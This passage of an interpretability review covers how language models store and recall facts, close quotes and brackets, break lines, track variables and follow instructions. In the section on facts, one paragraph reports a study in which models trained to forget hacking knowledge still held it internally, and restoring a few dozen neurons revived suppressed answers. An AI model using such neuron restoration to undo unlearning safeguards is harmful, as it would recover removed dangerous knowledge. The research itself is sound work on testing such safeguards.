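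According to *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), many causal traces of individual facts lack the division between an early site and a late one. The two-site pattern is probably more reliable as an average than as a description of any single fact.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how attention layers move the attribute out of the subject's position. They converted vectors inside the model into rankings of the whole vocabulary, and counted an "extraction" whenever the attribute ranked first in an attention layer's output. In those cases, the attribute's average rank at the subject's position was only 999.5. The attention heads therefore select one attribute from the many that the subject's vector carries, rather than just copying the most prominent item.

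Geva and colleagues also replaced the subject's vector with its version from earlier layers, before the MLPs had added much to it. This cut the extraction rate by up to 50%, which is good evidence that the additions matter. Many extractions still succeeded, presumably because those attributes were available from the start or came by another route.

### Finding a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues supported their conclusion by changing facts. Their method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the pattern of neuron activations that the subject produces, and the value is what the layer adds to the residual stream in response. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they look for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris", and change the matrix to

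new W = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ, where uᵀk = 1

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v. They choose u so that the outputs for other keys change as little as possible.

The edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and carried over best to reworded prompts at around the 18th of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, which roughly matched the tracing results. The researchers tested 7,500 facts in GPT-2 XL and 2,000 in GPT-J, and compared ROME with fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the new fact. In GPT-J, fine-tuning produced the new answer every time, but the model got nearly 90% of prompts about neighbouring subjects wrong. It is evidently easy to make a model give a new answer, so success at this is weak evidence that an edit has found where the original answer was stored.

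Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, observed that many studies had used edits to validate claims about where a model stores something. This test doesn't show whether edits work better where the tracing effect is stronger, whether the change requires editing that particular component, or whether editing a different one would work better. When Hase and colleagues directly compared tracing with editing, they found that the tracing results barely helped in choosing which layer to edit. They could often change a fact at a layer where tracing had found little effect.

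Every layer adds to the residual stream, which probably explains why an edit at any layer before the heads extract the attribute can put a new attribute there. The edit may leave the original attribute in the weights and add a stronger one.

ROME's edits are also narrower than a change in knowledge should be. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* tested the method in GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 7B and found much lower scores for symmetry and synonymy than for the edited sentence itself. Symmetry means that a model edited to give Rome as the capital of Canada should also name Canada when asked which country Rome is the capital of. Synonymy means that the edit should still hold when the wording changes, such as when a synonym replaces "toothache" in a sentence about seeing a dentist. The same method could also change grammar, making GPT-2 XL continue "The authors near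 the taxi drivers" with "is". This suggests that the edits alter associations between particular tokens, whether or not those associations are factual.

Bau Lab's *Factual Association*, a teaching page on this literature, summarizes the criticism similarly: many parameters and layers help retrieve a fact, so updating one matrix can leave the change incomplete or cause unintended changes. Causal tracing does show that the answer depends on information carried by activity at the subject's last token. But neither restoring activity nor editing a matrix establishes whether the weights in those layers store the fact.

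### Athletes and their sports

The most thorough attempt to answer that question was *Fact Finding*, a series of posts published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2023. Neel Nanda, who had also led the work on modular addition, led the project. The team wanted to explain a real case of superposition neuron by neuron. Facts seemed a promising choice because a model benefits from storing as many as it can but has a limited number of neurons.

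Google DeepMind began with the narrow task of naming the sports that athletes play. It studied Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, using prompts of the form "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The prompts covered about 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players.

The team then simplified the circuit. For athletes whose names have two tokens, attention in layers 0 and 1 copies the first name to the surname's position, where the model adds the two together. MLP layers 2 to 6 process the result. After layer 6, a linear classifier can identify the sport by taking a weighted sum of the vector's entries for each sport. A head in layer 16 does much the same when it moves the sport to the end of the prompt. This simplified model named the right sport for 86% of the athletes in a filtered set. This reduced the problem to explaining how about 50,000 neurons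 in five layers turn a name into one of three sports.

The simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons recognise a full name and directly write out what the model knows about the person. A neuron can do this by acting as an AND gate:

activation = max(0, [first name is Michael] + [surname is Jordan] − 1)

The two brackets equal 1 when true and 0 when false, so the neuron is active only for the full name. Many such neurons could work in parallel, each covering several athletes.

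The team tested three predictions of this hypothesis, and all three failed. One was that the MLP layers don't depend on one another's outputs, because each neuron works directly from the name. But when the researchers replaced the signal from one MLP layer to another with its average, performance dropped, particularly for signals from layer 2.

The hypothesis also implies that the same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The team found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could recall, ablated neurons one at a time, and compared the effects. A neuron's effect on one fact was almost uncorrelated with its effect on another. The only moderate correlation was between the year he entered the NBA and the year of an Olympics.

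The last prediction was that the neurons which most directly influence the sport are the ones that combine the names. To measure this, the team used a quantity that they call non-linear excess:

excess = A(Michael Jordan) − A(Keith Jordan) − A(Michael Smith) + A(Keith Smith)

Here A is a neuron's average activation for names of each kind. The excess is 0 if the neuron adds up evidence from the two names, and 1 if it is a perfect AND gate. In the median neuron, about 23% of the excess came from the neuron's own nonlinear step. The rest was already in its input, so earlier layers must have started combining the names.

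### Hashing and looking up

The researchers' other hypothesis was that the model works in two stages. Early layers would hash each name, scrambling it into a pattern unlike that of any other name, even one that shares a token with it. Later layers would then look up the sport for each pattern.

A short calculation shows why scrambling might help. Suppose a basketball neuron reads the plain sum of the two names, so that its input is s(first name) + s(surname), and it activates when the input exceeds a threshold t. It should activate for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan:

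s(Michael) + s(Jordan) > t and s(Tim) + s(Duncan) > t

Adding the two inequalities and regrouping the terms gives

[s(Michael) + s(Duncan)] + [s(Tim) + s(Jordan)] > 2t

At least one of the two brackets must therefore exceed t, so the neuron also activates for "Michael Duncan" or "Tim Jordan". Scrambling the names first removes this constraint.

The evidence on hashing was mixed. The MLP layers broke up the additive structure of the names, typically getting 60% to 70% of the way to eliminating it from their outputs. But a purely scrambled name should contain no readable information about the sport, yet linear classifiers predicted the sport better at each successive layer. The improvement was fairly smooth, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. Pure hashing should also treat known and unknown names alike, but the MLPs produced larger outputs for known names.

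The team rejected the strict version of the hypothesis and kept a weaker one, in which the early layers mostly scramble the names but also add some information about the sport. They admit this version is extremely hard to falsify. In one experiment, they removed from each athlete's vector everything it shared with the other athletes' vectors, and found that some information about baseball remained. They were initially excited by this as evidence for the weaker version, but later realised that the procedure does not reliably remove shared information when the vectors are noisy, so the result could not distinguish the explanations.

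One neuron in layer 5 was at least partly interpretable. It activated more for a baseball player than for another athlete about 89% of the time, and ablating it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Some of its effect came from amplifying information from earlier layers, but it could still identify baseball players fairly well without that information. On ordinary text, it also activated for "External" in "External Links" and for "goal" in "football goalkeeping". A reader of the post suggested that it activated for "goal" because it counts against American football, which has no goalkeepers. This is plausible because the neuron does suppress the football answer, but it doesn't explain "External Links".

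The project ended after six or seven person-months of full-time work. By then the researchers suspected that the lookup might be fundamentally uninterpretable, although they were far from confident. A network that solves a task by a general rule has to compute the intermediate results that the rule needs, and researchers can look for those. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball does not help in working out that George Brett plays baseball, so a network that memorises both facts needs no meaningful intermediate results. The team also trained small networks to memorise arbitrary labels for pairs of integers, and found these networks no easier to interpret, even though the team could generate all the data it wanted.

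The team recommended treating the early MLPs as a lookup table and studying what the resulting vectors represent and how later layers use them. This seems sensible, but one difficult case is limited evidence about facts in general. The team had 1,500 facts to constrain an account of 50,000 neurons, and had deliberately chosen facts with little underlying structure. Many other facts have more structure. For example, a person's name hints at their native language, so a model could partly infer that fact.

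### Answers that add up

Later work gave a more complicated account of how the model moves the answer out of the subject's position. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that several independent mechanisms contribute to the answer, and that any one of them may be too weak to produce it alone. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads attend to the Colosseum and raise the logits of its attributes, including those that aren't countries. Others attend to "country" and raise the logits of many countries, whatever the subject. Suppose the first group adds 2 to "Italy" and "Rome", and the second adds 2 to "Italy", "France" and "Spain". "Italy" then has the highest total, 4, although neither group alone puts it ahead of the others. Some heads do both, and MLP layers also contribute.

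Google DeepMind's project had found part of this pattern. The heads that carry an athlete's sport to the end of the prompt do so even when the prompt asks about something else. Additive mechanisms also make ablation harder to interpret. If a component adds only a little to the correct answer's large lead over other answers, removing it may not change the model's answer, so a researcher who measures only accuracy can miss it.

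In a November 2026 study from Anthropic's fellows programme, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap argue that researchers had found neurons hard to interpret partly because they looked at what activates a neuron and neglected what it adds to the residual stream. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" on two unrelated kinds of prompt, those about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and those about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron doesn't mention "John".

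Shone and Dunlap use the J-lens, which converts a neuron's output into words the model might go on to produce, to read what the neuron adds. They then switch neurons off to see whether the model loses a fact. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, removing a fact required changing between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested. The probability of the right answer's first token fell gradually as the researchers removed more neurons. When they changed the neurons involved in recalling that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead.

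Shone and Dunlap report that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, and conclude that facts are distributed but still readable. The gradual decline and the switch to Borges both fit the additive account. If some neurons contribute "Latin American writer" and others contribute the particular name, removing the second group should make the model guess another Latin American writer. But eighteen facts are a small sample, and "related" is a loose standard, because many of the roughly 460,000 neurons in a model this size will have something to do with novels or Latin America.

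According to 凤凰网, researchers in a companion study examined 23 models that developers had trained to forget knowledge useful for hacking. On a multiple-choice test, some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. But when the researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to the full text of the answers, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before that training. In several models, returning a few dozen neurons to their earlier state brought some suppressed answers back to the top. A model can therefore stop giving an answer while its weights still contain the fact, and the same could be true of a model with 273 neurons switched off.

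### Moving a fact and storing it

These studies suggest that a few components move a fact between positions in a way that researchers can follow, while storing it involves many neurons whose individual roles are unclear. The athlete study supports this fairly directly. The team identified which attention layers bring the two names together and a head that carries the sport to the end of the prompt, but could not explain how the layers in between produce the sport.

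The division is not clean, though. Geva and colleagues found that heads select an attribute as well as moving it, so the heads' own weights must hold some of the information needed to decode a subject's vector. Chughtai and colleagues found that several kinds of head contribute to recall on a single prompt. The stored content is easy to read once the early layers have produced it. Only one part of storage has resisted explanation, which is how the weights of the early MLPs turn a name into attributes. These findings concern single-step recall, and facts that the model has to chain together raise further problems.

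Shone and Dunlap's result doesn't yet explain that step. Their "John" neuron is in layer 28 of 32, near the output, where reading neurons can show which concepts support an answer without showing how the model got from a book's title to its author. Their method could be tried on the layers that perform the lookup. The result would be convincing if neuron descriptions based on some athletes correctly predicted how ablating those neurons would affect the model's answers about other athletes. The athlete study is somewhat encouraging. If neurons specialise in attributes rather than people, we would expect to find a baseball neuron, and different neurons that matter for different facts about Michael Jordan, as the study did.

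Whether "distributed but readable" counts as explained depends on the question. A list of a hundred or so labelled neurons explains why a model answered "Borges" on one prompt, provided that changing those neurons has the effects expected from their labels. The list is a much weaker explanation of how the model recalls facts in general. Five frequencies accounted for all 12,769 sums in the modular addition network, but each new fact may need its own list of neurons, even if the lists overlap.

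The lists may also get longer in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. Google's largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest (21.5% against 37.9%), but about twenty times as many neurons. Those figures cover language modelling as a whole, and nobody has shown that single facts follow the same trend. If they do, the explanation of a fact could become too long for a person to check, even if each neuron remained readable.

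## Case studies of code and text layout

Code looks easier to explain than factual recall, because much of it follows strict rules. A Python string that opens with a double quote must close with one, whatever the string contains. Researchers have explained in detail how models follow a few such rules, and how they perform a related skill, breaking lines of text at a fixed width. They have also made some progress on how models track the values of variables. They know much less about how a model writes a working program.

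### Transformers with most weights set to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the model instead of the tools used to study it. In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, nearly every neuron connects to every dimension, or channel, of the residual stream. The researchers trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually tightened this limit until the sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in 1,000. Each neuron could read from and write to just a few channels, which discouraged the model from spreading one concept across many of them.

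The team wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. An algorithm deleted neurons and channels by fixing their activations at the average over the training text. It kept as few as it could while holding the task loss at 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right token. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits did well on necessity as well as faithfulness.

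The clearest example is a circuit that closes a string with the matching quote. The opening token is a round bracket followed by a single or double quote. In an early MLP layer, one neuron is positive at this token for both kinds of quote, so it detects that a string has opened. A second neuron is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. The head's query is the same positive number whatever the last token is, so it attends to the opening quote and copies the second neuron's output to the last position. A positive output raises the logit of the closing double quote, and a negative one raises that of the single quote.

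The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and channels) and 9 connections. Its two neurons and the head's key and value channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough for a person to check what else they do. On ordinary code, some nodes have exactly the same meaning as in the task, but others also respond to other things.

### Brackets and variable types

A second task is to close a list with one square bracket or two, depending on how deeply the list is nested. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all earlier tokens, and this average represents the depth. A second head becomes active only when the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

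This explanation predicts errors. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but among 40 tokens they average 0.05, which is less than a single bracket among 10 tokens. The model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and Gao and colleagues found that it did. They also made it add an extra bracket to a flat list by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. The long-list error also appeared in dense models of similar ability. Predicting new mistakes is much stronger evidence for an explanation than a high faithfulness score on the prompts used to find it.

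But the bracket circuit is less tidy than the quote circuit. The researchers removed some apparently redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. The six channels in their account have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts the researchers left out have another 1,217.

The explanation of how the model tracks a variable's type is only partial. The code sets `current` to either an empty set or an empty string, and the model must later follow the name with `.add` or `+=`. One attention head copies the variable's name to the position of the value. When the name appears again, a second head uses it as both query and key to find that position, and copies the type forward. Gao and colleagues call the result a partially interpretable computation graph because the circuit does not separate into parts with one meaning each.

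The team chose these three tasks because their circuits looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In early results, the circuits also did much worse on a stricter test, in which researchers replace each supposedly irrelevant activation with values from random text rather than its average.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, partly because graphics processors work best on dense blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps that translate between their activities. When they changed the sparse model's quote-type channel and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quote. A similar test, on whether a line should end in a colon,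 had a weaker effect. These results suggest the two models represent quotes in related ways, but the findings are preliminary, and both models had only four layers.

Later work supports the claim that sparsity itself makes a model's parts easier to explain. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tested single weights in several models, including the OpenAI coding model, and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, which was not true of dense models.

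### Breaking lines at a fixed width

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a layout task in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model. Source code, emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so a model predicting such text has to predict where each line ends. The model receives tokens without labels for their length, so it has to count the characters in the current line. It also has to work out the width from earlier lines and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. In one prompt from the paper, the limit is 50 characters, the line has reached 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word does not fit, so the model starts a new line.

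The average residual stream activations for character counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve that spans about six dimensions, even though a simple linear readout predicts the count very accurately. A straight line would have to be extremely long to keep neighbouring counts distinguishable, while a separate dimension for each count would use far too much space. The curve is a compromise between the two, and in three dimensions it resembles the helix that other researchers found for numbers in arithmetic.

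To check that the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the count's position on it for that of another count, which changed whether the model broke the line. Ablating the six dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

The model detects the end of the line by comparing two curves, one for the current character count and one for the line width. Some attention heads rotate the curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. When the count is just short of the width, the query and key match strongly, and the head attends to the previous line break. A single head produces similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, but several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate.

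The model then has to compute whether the next word fits on the line. It represents the remaining space and the word's length in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. A classifier based on this boundary distinguished line breaks from other tokens fairly well on real text (an AUROC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

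Producing the count was the most complicated step. Several heads in the first layer each make a rough estimate from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and correct it for unusually long or short tokens. No single head could produce the curve, but the sum of five heads explains 93% of the variance in the count, and adding heads from the next layer raises this to 97%.

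The team also used its explanation to find inputs that disrupt the count. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", a marker that appears in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose shifted these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. The researchers tried 180 two-character strings. Most had only a moderate effect, and those that substantially disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code or separators.

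Separate features can also describe this behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that are active over overlapping ranges, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters, and that together reproduce the curve closely. They say they probably couldn't have found the mechanism without these features, since their first attempts with other methods failed. But they object that a list of features carries a "complexity tax", making the explanation needlessly complicated by turning one rotation of a curve into many interactions between separate features. A high score for an attribution graph therefore doesn't show that its explanation is as short as it could be.

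The researchers could simplify the explanation here because they knew which quantity to look for. They expect this to be harder for concepts with no obvious numerical scale. Even for line breaks, they left several questions open, including how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines and how it handles multi-token words.

### Following variables and running programs

Predicting a program's output requires more than knowing its layout. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on 17-line programs made of assignments such as `a = 5`, `b = a` and `c = b`. The last line names a variable whose value the model must predict, and that variable may be up to four assignments away from a number. Other chains of assignments serve as distractions.

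The model first learned to give the number from the first or second line, which brought its accuracy to 56%. It later learned a general method and got over 99.9% right. To trace this method, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain and patched in the resulting activity at different places. They found that attention heads pass the value from one assignment to the next, with one head taking part in both the second and third steps. The model also stores numbers and variable names in separate sets of dimensions. Swapping only the number dimensions changed the answer as intended in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name dimensions did so in 87%.

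The model kept using the shortcut alongside the general method. When the answer was on the first line, the model still mostly copied it directly to the end, so an account of either mechanism alone would cover only some of the programs. The account is also weakest for the longest chains, because with four assignments the signal disappeared after the second, although the model still answered correctly.

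In models trained on ordinary code, researchers have mostly found where program execution fails rather than how it works. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, gave 16 models 24,300 short Python programs with single-digit answers. At each layer, they tested whether a linear classifier could read the answer from the model's activity. They also copied that activity into a prompt with the question but no code, and checked whether the remaining layers could produce the answer. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open coding model, the classifier could read the answer about 11 layers before the point where the remaining layers could produce it.

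The gap mattered when functions called other functions. As call depth rose from one to three, the share of programs in which the answer became usable and the model then gave it fell from 61.1% to 2.5%, but the layer at which the classifier first found the answer barely changed. Some of these early readings may be luck, since there are only ten possible answers and the classifier makes a prediction at every layer. The main findings held when Chen and colleagues required correct predictions at two or three consecutive layers, but neighbouring layers are so similar that this only partly removes the doubt.

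The team also compared loops with the same steps written out. Models find the written-out version harder, and in 107 matched pairs, the difference arose mainly in the late MLP layers. Copying the outputs of two of these layers from the loop version into the written-out version closed 82.6% of the gap in the right answer's logit, but corrected only 13 of 70 wrong answers. The result shows which layers matter but not what they compute, because both versions have the same answer and the copied activity may simply contain it. Experiments on arithmetic neurons shared between equations and code have the same problem.

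### Predicting whether code is correct

Two studies looked for internal signs that a model's code will fail. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, examined sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, just before it began to answer basic Python problems. One feature predicted incorrect code with an F1 score of 0.821. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged programs that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong programs that are flagged).

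That F1 score is much less impressive than it looks, because the model solved only 29.9% of the problems. A rule that flags every program as incorrect would have a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.82. The feature's AUROC is a better measure, and at about 0.6 it is not far above chance.

Tahimic and Cheng also tried to improve the code by strengthening another feature. This fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs but broke 14.66% of the right ones. For every 100 problems, it fixed about three programs and broke about four. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights broke 83.6% of correct programs, compared with 19.0% for an unrelated feature. However, the model then often wrote only comments or nothing at all, so the direction may be necessary for writing any code rather than for writing correct code.

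He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, built an attribution graph for each line of code that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B wrote. They summarised each graph with statistics such as its number of active features and the influence of its error nodes, and trained a classifier on these statistics to detect wrong lines. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.80 for Python, compared with about 0.51 for methods based on the model's confidence. GPT-4o, rather than tests, decided which lines counted as wrong, so the classifier may partly have learned to predict GPT-4o's judgement.

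He and colleagues take their results as evidence that different programming languages share signs of error. The transfer results give this little support, since a classifier trained on Java reached only 0.55 on Python. They also describe a faulty binary search that could loop forever. Suppressing a single feature made the model write `high = mid - 1` instead of `high = mid`. This is a promising example of tracing a bug to a cause, but it is only one case. The classifier can flag a suspicious line without showing how the model came to write it.

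### Writing a whole function

No published study appears to explain how a language model chooses an algorithm or writes a whole function. The closest work is probably *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), which tested whether Gemma-2-2B represents a later token in advance and whether that representation influences the tokens in between. On basic Python problems, the model planned in some cases and improvised in others, with no clear pattern. It sometimes planned towards a wrong answer.

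Much of this gap probably comes from the choice of tasks. A closing quote, a line break and a single digit each give researchers one token to explain and an obvious alternative to compare it with, while a function has many tokens and many correct versions. The models also limit what can be studied, because one that fails 70% of basic exercises produces few successes to explain. Few researchers seem to have tried to explain whole functions, so the lack of an explanation is weak evidence that none can be found.

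However, the choice of tasks accounts for only part of the difference in how well they are explained. All of Gao and colleagues' tasks have the same two-choice format, yet their explanation of quotes is nearly complete and their explanation of variable types is not. Chen and colleagues' programs have single-digit answers, but the mechanism that produces them is still largely unknown. This suggests that tasks are harder to explain when the answer depends on what the code does rather than on its form, even if the answer is only one token long. The evidence is limited because it comes from a few tasks in very different models.

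Researchers could test whether output length is the main obstacle to explaining how models write code by studying cases where a single token reveals the choice of algorithm. For example, the first word of a function's body may show whether the model is about to use a loop or a recursive call. If existing methods could explain that choice in a capable model, length would look like the main obstacle. If they failed, the difficulty would more likely lie in the computation behind the choice.

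## Case studies of instruction following and refusal

Following an instruction usually takes many tokens and has many acceptable results, as does writing a whole function. If a user asks for a summary without commas, the condition applies to every token of the reply, and a huge number of summaries would satisfy it. A model can also word a refusal in many different ways.

The usual methods are hard to apply to instruction following. Measuring a logit difference requires a right token and a wrong one, but a model told to avoid commas can do so by choosing a different sentence structure several words earlier. Activation patching requires a second input that differs in only one respect. Changing "France" to "Italy" still leaves the model naming a capital, whereas changing one instruction to another usually changes the task. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise both problems in *Weight Patching*.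 Limits on line length are easier to study because the model acts on them at one identifiable token, the line break.

Sun and colleagues measured the model's internal state as well as its output. For each instruction, they found a direction in the residual stream that separates prompts with the instruction from the same prompts without it, then measured how closely the model's activity matched that direction. They took the instructions from IFEval, a benchmark with 25 types of instruction that a program can check. Only six types gave a direction strong enough to use, and all six concern form, such as writing in capitals or avoiding commas. One of the most detailed accounts of instruction following thus leaves out most of the benchmark. It also doesn't cover instructions like "be tactful", which IFEval excludes because no simple program can check them.

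### Vectors that carry a task

Earlier work avoided these difficulties by using tasks with very short answers. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models a list of examples, such as words paired with their opposites, followed by a new word. They recorded each attention head's average output at the last token of these prompts. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so the prompt no longer showed the task, inserted one head's average output at a time, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

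The researchers selected the ten attention heads in GPT-J with the largest effects across all tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task. When the researchers added this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model, GPT-J often performed the task on a single word with no examples. Its average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only words that the model got right when it had ten examples.

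A function vector specifies the task but doesn't explain how the model does it. The antonym vector is the same whether the word is "hot" or "tall", so other parts of the model must still find the opposite. The vector also lost most of its effect when researchers added it in late layers, which suggests that it triggers later computation instead of supplying the answer.

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, used a similar idea for instructions that apply to a whole reply. They took pairs of prompts, such as a request for facts about a footballer with and without the condition that the answer be valid JSON (a data format), and computed

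v = average of (activity with the instruction − activity without it)

at the last token of the prompt. They then added a scaled version of v at every token while the model answered prompts that didn't contain the instruction. Across four models, compliance with formatting instructions rose from about 10% to about 30%. The first figure isn't zero because a reply sometimes meets a condition by accident. When the prompt did contain the instruction, compliance was already between 60% and 90%, and steering noticeably improved only two of the models.

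Steering did little for instructions to end with a particular sentence, probably because the average mixes many different sentences together. In a few cases, steering produced nonsense or repetition. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) calls this "oversteering" and describes it as a general weakness of steering methods.

The strangest failure came from a vector computed from prompts that forbid a word. It made the model more likely to use the word, presumably because those prompts mention it. Stolfo and colleagues instead computed a vector for including the word and subtracted it, which worked. The model probably obeys the written instruction differently, though. The instruction seems to make the forbidden word more prominent inside the model, so some other mechanism must turn that prominence into avoidance, and subtracting a vector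 bypasses that mechanism.

### Probes that predict compliance

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from a model's activity. In *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) paired five types of instruction with the same 100 tasks. They trained probes to predict whether a model's reply would comply, before the model had written any of it. On new tasks with familiar types of instruction, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88 in four models. On new types of instruction they scored 0.50 to 0.56, close to chance, and training on 25 types gave similar results. Steering along the probe's direction raised compliance by only two to six percentage points.

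Probes can also score highly for unremarkable reasons. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied how models represent instructions of different priority, and its best probe scored 0.97. But surface features of the prompts were enough to score about 0.80, which the paper argues is the right baseline, rather than chance. It also points out that a model that produces two different outcomes must represent the difference somewhere, so finding a readable direction is expected and is weak evidence about how the model reaches either outcome.

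In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) used probes to test whether models have one general signal for compliance. They tested three models on nine instructions, which covered properties such as word count, JSON format, sentiment and formality. In Llama 3.1 8B, a general probe trained on all nine had an average accuracy of 0.72, while the specialised probes ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. Probes transferred well between some related instructions but poorly between most others. Removing the information used by the general probe had little effect on most of the specialised ones. They conclude that models follow instructions by coordinating many separate skills.

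That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment tests it only indirectly. The researchers probed the models while the models processed prompts paired with existing replies, not while they wrote their own. The replies came from text collections and from four models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, which were also probed. To make incorrect examples, the researchers paired a prompt with a reply to a different version of it, such as a 20-word sentence for a prompt that asked for five words. The probes therefore measure whether a model recognises that a text satisfies an instruction, which may involve different parts of the model from those that write such a text.

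The design also undermines a second conclusion, that models monitor compliance as they write and do not plan it in advance. This conclusion rests on probes that were near chance before the reply began. At that point the model has processed only the prompt, which contains no information about whether the researchers would attach a correct or an incorrect reply, so the probes would have failed even if the model planned compliance in advance. Heo and colleagues, who labelled each prompt by whether the probed model's own reply complied, did find a signal at that stage.

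### Shared and specialised parts

In two Llama models, written instructions and examples engaged mostly different heads, which suggests that the models don't have a single mechanism for working out what to do. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, computed function vectors for about 50 tasks from short written instructions and compared them with vectors from examples. The 20 most important heads for each kind of prompt shared only four in Llama-3.1-8B and seven in Llama-3.2-3B. The effect of instructions was also spread over more heads.

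Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found much more overlap. They looked for heads whose outputs, when converted into words, describe the task. For antonyms, some heads promote "opposite" and "reverse". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on average, 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt used instructions or examples. Inserting their average activity into prompts that lacked task information recovered 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task. Strengthening the heads also made some failing prompts work.

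The two results are compatible because the teams selected heads differently. Davidson and colleagues ranked heads by how much they raised the probability of the right answer. Yang and colleagues selected heads by their output, using a loose criterion under which a head qualified if one of its top ten words described the task on at least 10% of prompts. A model could have shared heads that name the task and mostly separate heads that do more to produce the answer. Both studies mainly used simple tasks such as antonyms and capitals, so neither shows what happens with an instruction that governs a long reply.

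Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, created unusually well-matched prompts by changing the question and keeping the subject the same. For example, the model sees the name of an animal and must give either its typical colour or whether it can fly. The researchers replaced the instruction with a filler token and copied into it the model's activity from the end of the original instruction. Copying two layers together often helped more than the sum of copying each one separately:

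effect(layers i and j) > effect(layer i) + effect(layer j)

Bigoulaeva and colleagues found this pattern in all the OLMo-2 models they tested, which have 1 and 7 billion parameters. Most searches for circuits score one component at a time and can miss combinations of components. The researchers propose that these representations select which later pathways the model uses. They found that a base model could already form the representations, but that the representations selected pathways only after instruction tuning (further training on instructions and replies).

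Sun and colleagues give the most complete outline of the stages of instruction following. They copied the weights of single components from an instruction-tuned model into its base version and checked whether the direction for an instruction reappeared. In their account, neurons in early layers detect the instruction, attention heads in the middle layers collect and route the result, and later neurons turn it into output. On the task of writing in capitals, ablating a few of the middle heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them alone recovered little. Ablating early neurons also damaged performance, and restoring them alone recovered more of it.

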